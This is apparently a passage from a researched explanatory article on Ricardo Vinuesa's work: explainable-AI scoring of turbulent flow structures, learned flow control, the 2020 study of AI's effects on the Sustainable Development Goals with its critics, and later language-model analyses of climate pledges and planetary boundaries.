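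The controllers also use velocities inside the flow as input. The group's prediction networks could estimate these from wall measurements, but they were trained on uncontrolled flow. Blowing and suction change both the turbulence and the wall signals, so the networks would probably need training on controlled flow as well.

Font and colleagues accept that learned control is harder to implement in the real world than periodic control, because real jets respond late and imperfectly. They propose continuing the training in the laboratory with the actual jets, so that the controller learns to compensate for these faults. They cite experiments in which other groups have done this.

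A more recent experiment supports the idea. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow*, Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth (2026) trained a controller in real time in a wind tunnel, using a widening passage where the airflow tends to separate from the wall. The learned control achieved a forward-flow fraction (the share of the flow near the wall that moves downstream instead of backwards) of about 53%, compared with about 40% for conventional periodic control and 51% for an optimised version. Learning on real hardware is therefore feasible, but it performed only slightly better than well-tuned periodic control. The researchers work at two German universities and are not part of Vinuesa's group.

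### Scoring the parts of a turbulent flow

A controller would need fewer jets and sensors if engineers knew which parts of the flow to act on. Researchers have long looked for these parts among coherent structures, organised patterns that last for some time amid the turbulence. The main candidates are streaks, vortices, and regions of intense Reynolds stress, such as sweeps and ejections, where fluctuations carry a lot of momentum towards or away from the wall. Each definition starts from a particular physical effect, so a researcher who uses it has already partly decided which parts of the flow matter.

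Vinuesa has worked on an alternative with Andrés Cremades, formerly at KTH and now an assistant professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València, and Sergio Hoyas, a professor of aerospace engineering there. They train a network to predict the flow a short time ahead, then use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to measure how much each part of the present flow contributes to the prediction. SHAP is based on a 1953 method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players.

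In a made-up example with two structures, A and B, the prediction error is 10 with neither structure in the input, 6 with only A, 7 with only B, and 2 with both. Adding A reduces the error by 4 if B is absent and by 5 if B is present, so A scores 4.5 on average. Adding B reduces it by 3 if A is absent and by 4 if A is present, so B scores 3.5. The scores add up to 8, the total reduction. With more structures, SHAP averages over all the orders in which they could be added. Removing one structure at a time would miss how their effects depend on each other.

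*Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning* (Cremades, Hoyas and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2024) first applied this to regions of intense Reynolds stress. The study used 6,000 snapshots from direct numerical simulation of channel flow at a friction Reynolds number of 125. The network predicted the velocity 5 viscous time units ahead with an error of about 2%.

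Ejections received 75% of the total score and sweeps 22%, which agrees with the traditional view that these two motions matter most. However, large structures score highly partly because they are large. Per unit of volume, sweeps received 44%, ejections 42% and the two other kinds of Reynolds-stress event 14%, and the close relationship between a structure's score and its Reynolds stress essentially disappeared. Some small structures that earlier methods missed because they carry little stress scored highly for their size.

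The team repeated the analysis on measurements from a plate towed through a water tank, at a friction Reynolds number of 1,377. The pattern was similar, with sweeps somewhat more important than in the simulation. The method is useful here because it needs only data to train a network, whereas rerunning a flow with small changes requires a full simulation. The measurements did not resolve the region below a y⁺ of about 40, so the team could not use them to test the method closest to the wall.

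Scoring predefined structures misses any important region outside their definitions. In the 2024 paper, the team therefore scored individual points in the water-tank data and found that the high-scoring regions overlapped with the Reynolds-stress events by only about 70%. Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa extended this point-by-point scoring to the whole three-dimensional channel in *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence* (2025). They released a preprint in October 2024, while Vinuesa was still at KTH, and Michigan announced the study in November 2025.

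The smaller of the two simulations had 22 million grid points, far too many to add in every order. The team used a faster approximation, gradient SHAP. It starts from the mean flow r, blends in the actual flow x step by step, and records how sensitive the prediction error F is to each point along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over the blends from r to x.

The team then marked the regions with the highest scores and compared them with the traditional structures, at friction Reynolds numbers of 125 and 550. Regions of intense Reynolds stress covered about 60% of the high-scoring volume at the lower Reynolds number and 50% at the higher one. Vortices overlapped with it by less than 20%. Streaks covered almost 90% of it at y⁺ values between about 10 and 50. However, streaks are large at that height, so some of the overlap would occur by chance.

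The best match changed with distance from the wall: sweeps very close to it, streaks at a y⁺ of about 15, and mainly ejections further out. In Michigan Engineering's *AI for studying turbulence* (2025), Vinuesa concludes that each classical view alone gives "a partial story", but that together they come closer to the whole one. This is more measured than the claim in the DEEPCONTROL report that the most important regions are not those identified by classical knowledge. The two sets of regions overlap substantially, and the 2024 scores for sweeps and ejections largely confirmed what researchers already believed.

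The Michigan announcement also credits SHAP and reinforcement learning with reducing friction on an aircraft wing by 30%. The main text of the 2025 paper does not report this result. It analyses flow in channels and cites a separate preprint by Beneitez, Cremades, Guastoni and Vinuesa on control.

### Importance and physical cause

A high score means that the network's prediction depends strongly on a region, but changing that region in a real flow might not change what happens next. A network can rely on a region because it contains information about the cause, even if the cause lies elsewhere. Replacing part of a flow with the mean can also create a combination that never occurs in nature, and a network's predictions may be unreliable for inputs so unlike its training data.

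Cremades and colleagues sometimes write that the scores "quantify the causal importance" of each point. Elsewhere they more carefully describe the scores as identifying the most influential points in the causal relationships that the network has detected. They also point out that the scores depend on what the model is used to predict, which in their study was the velocity 5 viscous time units ahead. Doubling the interval gave similar results, but they expect that a much longer interval, or a model that predicts wall friction, could pick out different structures. *One important step to solve turbulence*, a post about the study, presents this flexibility as an advantage, because researchers can answer almost any question about the flow by changing how SHAP evaluates importance. The method doesn't require researchers to choose a type of structure in advance, but they still choose the outcome,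 the time interval and the reference flow, so there is no single ranking of what matters in turbulence.

The direct way to test for cause is to disturb a region and rerun the simulation. Osawa and Jiménez did this for a channel in 2024 and found that sweeps near the wall had the greatest influence, in line with the SHAP results there. The 2025 team also compared its scores with the known causes in simple mathematical systems. *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence* (November 2026) describes the evidence from such systems and from flow control as an association between SHAP scores and proxies for cause. This makes high-scoring regions good candidates for control, but researchers still need to test each one by changing it in an experiment or simulation.

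Researchers have also extended the method from channels to wings. *Unveiling wing turbulence dynamics through explainable deep learning* (2026) builds on earlier work on the same subject by Molina-Casino, Cremades, Hoyas, Vinuesa and others. Wings are a harder test because a ranking obtained in a channel may not hold under rising pressure.

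## The 2020 study of AI and the Sustainable Development Goals

Vinuesa led the study with Francesco Fuso Nerini, who studies energy systems at KTH. Both were assistant professors there when it appeared in *Nature Communications* on January 13, 2020. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets.

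The authors explained why they began the study in two posts for the publisher's website. *Opportunities and challenges of AI to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals* says that the public, policymakers and even AI developers seemed not to understand what the technology could do or what risks it carried. Nobody had systematically assessed its effects on society and the planet, and the goals offered a ready-made list of things to check. The other post, *Using the Sustainable Development Goals to understand and guide AI*, places the study in a line of research that had used the goals to examine energy, water, food and climate policy. Fuso Nerini had led two such studies, on energy in 2017 and on climate action in 2019.

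Neither post gives a personal reason for Vinuesa's move into the subject, but he had already published on related topics. The study cites two of his earlier papers, one on sustainable data centres and one on heat loss from solar receiver tubes. He had also worked with Azizpour on predicting turbulence.

### The team

Vinuesa and Fuso Nerini listed the topics they needed to cover and looked for people through their own networks. The preprint of the same title (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2019) shows who led the assessment of each goal, and some goals had more than one lead.

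| Author | Field and institution | Goals led |
|---|---|---|
| Ricardo Vinuesa | Fluid mechanics, KTH | 1 (poverty), 4 (education), 9 (industry), 10 (inequality), 11 (cities), 12 (consumption) |
| Francesco Fuso Nerini | Energy systems, KTH | 7 (energy), 8 (work and growth), 12, 13 (climate) |
| Hossein Azizpour | Machine learning, KTH | 3 (health), 17 (partnerships) |
| Iolanda Leite | Robotics, KTH | 16 (peace and justice) |
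| Madeline Balaam | Interaction design, KTH | 2 (hunger), 5 (gender equality), 17 |
| Anna Felländer | Digital economics, AI Sustainability Center | 8, 12, 17 |
| Simone Langhans | Ecology, Basque Centre for Climate Change and University of Otago | 6 (water), 10, 15 (life on land) |
| Sami Domisch | Freshwater ecology, Leibniz Institute of Freshwater Ecology and Inland Fisheries | 14 (life below water) |
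| Virginia Dignum | AI ethics, Umeå University | None |
| Max Tegmark | Physics and AI, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | None |

According to the preprint's contribution statement, Vinuesa and Fuso Nerini conceived, designed and wrote the paper and coordinated the other authors. Azizpour, Leite, Balaam, Domisch, Felländer and Langhans helped with the design and wrote sections. Dignum reviewed sections, and Tegmark reviewed the whole paper and was its final editor. Dignum and Tegmark, the two authors best known for their views on AI and society, therefore did not assess any of the goals. Vinuesa led or co-led the assessment of six goals, more than anyone else. These included poverty and education, which are well outside his training.

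### How the team assessed a target

The team defined AI broadly as any software that can perceive, make decisions, predict, find patterns in data, interact with people or reason logically. They accepted as evidence published research on real-world uses and laboratory tests, reports from bodies such as the UN, and documented commercial applications. They excluded media reports, public beliefs and educated guesses.

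For each goal, the lead assessors searched the literature and recorded any evidence that AI could help or hinder each target. On some goals, other authors then added to the analysis. A reviewer who had taken no part in the analysis challenged the reasoning, and the assessors and reviewer revised the result until they agreed. According to the preprint, the process took about six months of regular meetings.

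The study used a form of expert elicitation, a structured method for turning specialists' judgements into findings. The authors served as the experts themselves instead of questioning outsiders. For eight of the 17 goals, the preprint lists only one assessor and one reviewer, so the consensus on each of those goals depended mainly on two people. The team also held workshops to discuss one another's work.

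One published study was enough to link AI to a target, though most targets had several. For example, Target 1.1 calls for an end to extreme poverty by 2030. The UN defined extreme poverty in 2015 as living on less than $1.25 a day. Vinuesa assessed the poverty goal and Balaam reviewed it. According to the study, AI can help by identifying poor areas in satellite images and so encouraging international action, a claim that cites a 2016 paper in *Science* by Neal Jean and colleagues. AI may also hinder progress by raising the qualifications that jobs require and so increasing inequality, for which the study cites a 2018 conference paper by A. Nagano on automation in developing countries.

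Target 1.1 therefore counts once in each total, although neither piece of evidence shows an effect on poverty itself. A map of poor areas reduces poverty only if someone acts on it, and stricter job requirements can widen inequality without pushing anyone below the poverty line.

The preprint treated all links as equal. For the published version, the team graded each reference by how well its evidence fitted the question:

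- **A (weight 1):** sophisticated tools and data on the specific issue, with results that could apply more widely.
- **B (weight 0.75):** data on the specific issue, but with limited wider application.
- **C (weight 0.5):** anecdotal or qualitative evidence.
- **D (weight 0.25):** purely theoretical or speculative work.

The team scored each target separately for benefit and harm, using the highest evidence weight for each. A target with one B-grade study of a benefit and two studies of harm, graded A and D, would score 0.75 for benefit and 1 for harm. By including grade D, the team seems to have readmitted some of the conjecture it had ruled out, though at a quarter of the full weight.

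### Results and the overlap between them

The preprint reported that AI could help with 128 targets and hinder 58. In the published version, the totals rose to 134 (79%) and 59 (35%). Four of the six targets added to the first total were in the economic group. The table gives the published results, with the evidence weights applied in the last two columns. Some figures were calculated by subtracting others in the paper.

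| Group | Targets | Helped | Hindered | Helped, weighted | Hindered, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 82 | 67 (82%) | 31 (38%) | 77% | 25% |
| Economy | 60 | 42 (70%) | 20 (33%) | 55% | 23% |
| Environment | 27 | 25 (93%) | 8 (30%) | 85% | 12% |
| All | 169 | 134 (79%) | 59 (35%) | 71% | 23% |

At least 24 targets must be in both the helped and hindered groups, because the two totals add up to 193 and there are only 169 targets. KTH's press release, *How AI will affect UN goals for climate, development and global stability* (2020), obscured this overlap by reporting that 134 targets could benefit from AI "while another 59 goals would not". The word "another" implies two separate groups. The release also confused targets with goals, of which there are only 17, and described possible harm as a lack of benefit. It said AI had "a positive impact of 79 percent", although 79% is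 the share of targets for which the team found some evidence of a benefit, however small. Hansson repeated both statements in Umeå University's announcement.

The weighted percentages count each target according to the strength of its evidence, so they are not shares of targets. A target whose best evidence is grade B counts as three-quarters of a target. Dividing the weighted figures by the unweighted ones gives an average weight of about 0.90 for benefits and 0.66 for harms, so the evidence of harm was weaker as well as scarcer. For the poverty goal, weighting cut the share of targets hindered by 43 percentage points, equivalent to three of its seven targets.

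Evidence of environmental harm was the weakest. In the preprint, Vinuesa and his coauthors reported finding that better information about ecosystems might drive over-exploitation, but in the published version they called this a conjecture that nobody had sufficiently documented.

### Limits and criticism

The authors warn against treating the larger total as proof that AI does more good than harm. Researchers and companies have an interest in publishing positive results, and harms can take longer to appear and are harder to measure. Many studies of benefits took place in laboratories, with small datasets or prototypes, so they do not show what would happen in wider use. The authors found only a few examples of AI applied to the goals in countries without strong AI research. They acknowledge that their literature search was not exhaustive and that the results represent their own perspective.

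The method also does not account for the size of each effect. Software that detects oil spills counts once as helping to reduce marine pollution, however many spills it prevents, if any. The weights do not correct for this because they measure the quality of the evidence. The count also excludes the effects of one target on another, although Fuso Nerini's 2019 paper had found that action on climate change could undermine 12 other goals.

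Some of the evidence of harm is not specific to AI. On energy demand, Vinuesa and colleagues cite Bitcoin's electricity consumption and an estimate that information and communications technology as a whole could use up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2030.

In *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2020 study and a later one for treating AI as a single thing. A weather forecast, a medical diagnosis system and a chatbot all count as AI under the 2020 definition, but their effects on poverty or the climate have little in common. A government deciding which of them to fund or restrict would learn little from the study's totals.

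*The Problem of Sustainable AI*, an essay published by Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, argues that enthusiasm for using AI against climate change rests on faith in technical fixes and draws support away from genuine climate solutions. The essay cites the 2020 study as a "meta-study", which is misleading if it suggests that the team combined measured effects. The study is also a poor example of uncritical enthusiasm, since its authors call for regulation and warn about inequality and energy use. However, its main finding, that AI could help achieve 134 of the goals' targets and may hinder 59, is easy to quote without those warnings.

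Vinuesa and Fuso Nerini themselves criticize this type of method in *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy* (2025), which they co-wrote with Larosa, Hoyas and others. They write that researchers usually rely on groups of experts to find links between goals, and that the experts' long manual procedures are hard to replicate and open to selection bias. They do not single out the 2020 study, but the description fits it. Different experts might well have reached different totals.

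### Later evidence

Palliyil and colleagues reviewed 131 papers to assess AI that people actually use. They recorded 342 mentions of applications that individuals can choose to adopt, such as voice assistants and learning tools. About 90% were already in use. They scored each application's effect on the relevant goals from −3 to +3, and the average was slightly positive, at +1.02. Goal 16, on peace, justice and institutions, was the exception at −0.21, because of uses such as misinformation and deceptive chatbots.

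This is weak confirmation of the 2020 study, although the team presents it as consistent with that study. Almost two-thirds of the applications had no information about their impact. Of the 121 that did, 117 relied on earlier literature and the other four were speculative, so any bias towards positive results in that literature would carry over to the review. When a paper described both benefits and harms for the same goal, the team counted only the benefit if the harm seemed avoidable with careful design. The 2020 study's method of counting both was better.

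The two studies differ most on poverty. Vinuesa and colleagues concluded that AI could help with every target under the poverty goal, whereas Palliyil and colleagues linked none of their applications directly to it. *Artificial intelligence in sustainable development research* (Gohr, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) examined 792 articles, mostly highly cited ones, and found seven reviews but no empirical studies on applying AI to poverty.

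Gohr and colleagues found none partly because of how they searched, since Jean's satellite paper is an empirical study of this kind. They looked for articles that used terms for both AI and sustainability, which would miss work on poverty that didn't mention sustainability. Even so, five years after the 2020 study, there was still little evidence that AI had reduced poverty. They also found that few studies combined advanced AI with deep knowledge of sustainability, which the 2020 team had tried to do by recruiting across disciplines.

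### Indicators, regulation and the pandemic

Several members of the team continued to work together. According to Vinuesa's publication list, in 2020 he wrote a paper on contact-tracing apps with Dignum, Andreas Theodorou and Manuela Battaglini. The paper proposed a framework for judging the apps on social as well as technical grounds.

In 2021, Shivam Gupta led a follow-up to the 2020 study with Vinuesa, Fuso Nerini, Felländer, Langhans, Domisch, Tegmark and Battaglini. They examined indicators, the statistics the UN uses to measure progress, rather than targets. For target 1.1, the indicator is the share of the population below the international poverty line. This is a stricter test than the earlier one, because a satellite map of poor areas does not by itself change that share.

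Vinuesa also joined the AI Sustainability Center, Felländer's organisation in Stockholm, which worked on the ethical and social risks of AI. He listed it as a second affiliation on *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals* (2021), a short opinion piece he wrote with Hoe-Han Goh, a systems biologist at the National University of Malaysia. Goh and Vinuesa argue that rules should cover specific applications instead of AI technology in general. They believe such rules would be easier to enforce and would leave more room for research. They also support adding an 18th goal, on digital technologies, which the Montreal Statement on Sustainability in the Digital Age had proposed. The paper draws many of its examples from farming and does not test whether regulation by application works better.

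In the same year, Vinuesa and Beril Sirmacek published a short article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on using interpretable deep learning to help achieve the goals. The article connected his sustainability work with his engineering research, which also uses explainable AI.

### Reading climate pledges with language models

From 2022, Vinuesa worked on the goals with a group of researchers in Spain, including J. Alberto Conejero, a mathematician at the Universitat Politècnica de València, and Javier García-Martínez, a chemist at the University of Alicante. Sergio Hoyas, his collaborator on explainable AI for turbulence, also took part. Their early papers used AI to classify research, including aerospace engineering research, by the goals it served.

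Francesca Larosa, a climate economist, joined KTH as a postdoctoral researcher on a related project that Vinuesa and Fuso Nerini led. Digital Futures, a research centre based at KTH, funded the project. The project aimed to find seldom-reported links between the goals, according to the centre's article *AI researcher in SvD Näringsliv*.

In 2023, Larosa, Vinuesa, Fuso Nerini and the Spanish group published the comment "Halting generative AI advancements may slow down progress in climate research" in *Nature Climate Change*. It appeared shortly after the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Vinuesa and Fuso Nerini, who led the 2020 study, and Tegmark, its final editor, were now on different sides of a public argument about AI.

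The 2025 paper by Larosa and colleagues describes what happened when they tried to replace expert panels with language models. One of their tasks was to compare the goals with countries' climate pledges under the Paris Agreement. They tested two approaches:

- **A specialised model:** they matched each paragraph to the goal whose UN description it most resembled. ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate texts, then classified the paragraph's tone as negative, neutral or positive.
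- **A general model:** they asked Google's Gemini 1.0 to name the three most important goals in a text. They tried three versions of the question, asking for the goals that were most dominant, most relevant or most prominent.

The models sorted and summarised the documents well, but people still had to make decisions at several stages, including when preparing the text. For example, the software at first split Andorra's pledge into 1,358 fragments, which the team had to merge into 221 usable paragraphs. This approach is easier to repeat than a series of expert meetings, but the results depend on the researchers' choices of model, wording and text.

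### Beyond the 2030 deadline

Fuso Nerini was the lead author of a 2024 article in *Nature*, "Extending the Sustainable Development Goals to 2050 – a road map". Vinuesa was one of its ten authors, along with the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Jeffrey Sachs and the Earth-system scientist Johan Rockström. The article is about extending the goals beyond their current 2030 deadline, and AI is only part of its subject.

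Vinuesa continued this line of research after he moved to Michigan. *Exploring the interplay between Planetary Boundaries and Sustainable Development Goals* (Rhomrasi, Manchón and colleagues, 2025) names the 2020 study as its inspiration. Its co-authors include Vinuesa, Fuso Nerini, Hoyas, Conejero and García-Martínez. Planetary boundaries are nine limits on human pressure on the Earth, covering processes such as climate change and ocean acidification. The team used Gemini 1.5 Flash to read 40,037 climate articles in full and classify the links between these boundaries and the 17 goals.

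At first, the model classified 44.9% of the links as trade-offs, in which progress on a goal puts more pressure on a boundary. A second Google model, designed for reasoning, checked whether the text supported each classification, and the share fell to 21.1%. Many of the rejected trade-offs were "double negatives", in which two things get worse together because of a shared cause. For example, the first model labelled 75.5% of the links between ocean acidification and life below water as trade-offs. The second model reclassified 97.5% of those as double negatives, because carbon dioxide emissions worsen acidification and harm marine life.

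Checking one language model with another is not independent proof, because the two may make the same mistakes. The team also worked with whole goals rather than individual targets, because classifying links for all 169 targets would have taken too much effort. The analysis is less detailed in this respect than the one ten people completed in 2020, though it covers far more literature.
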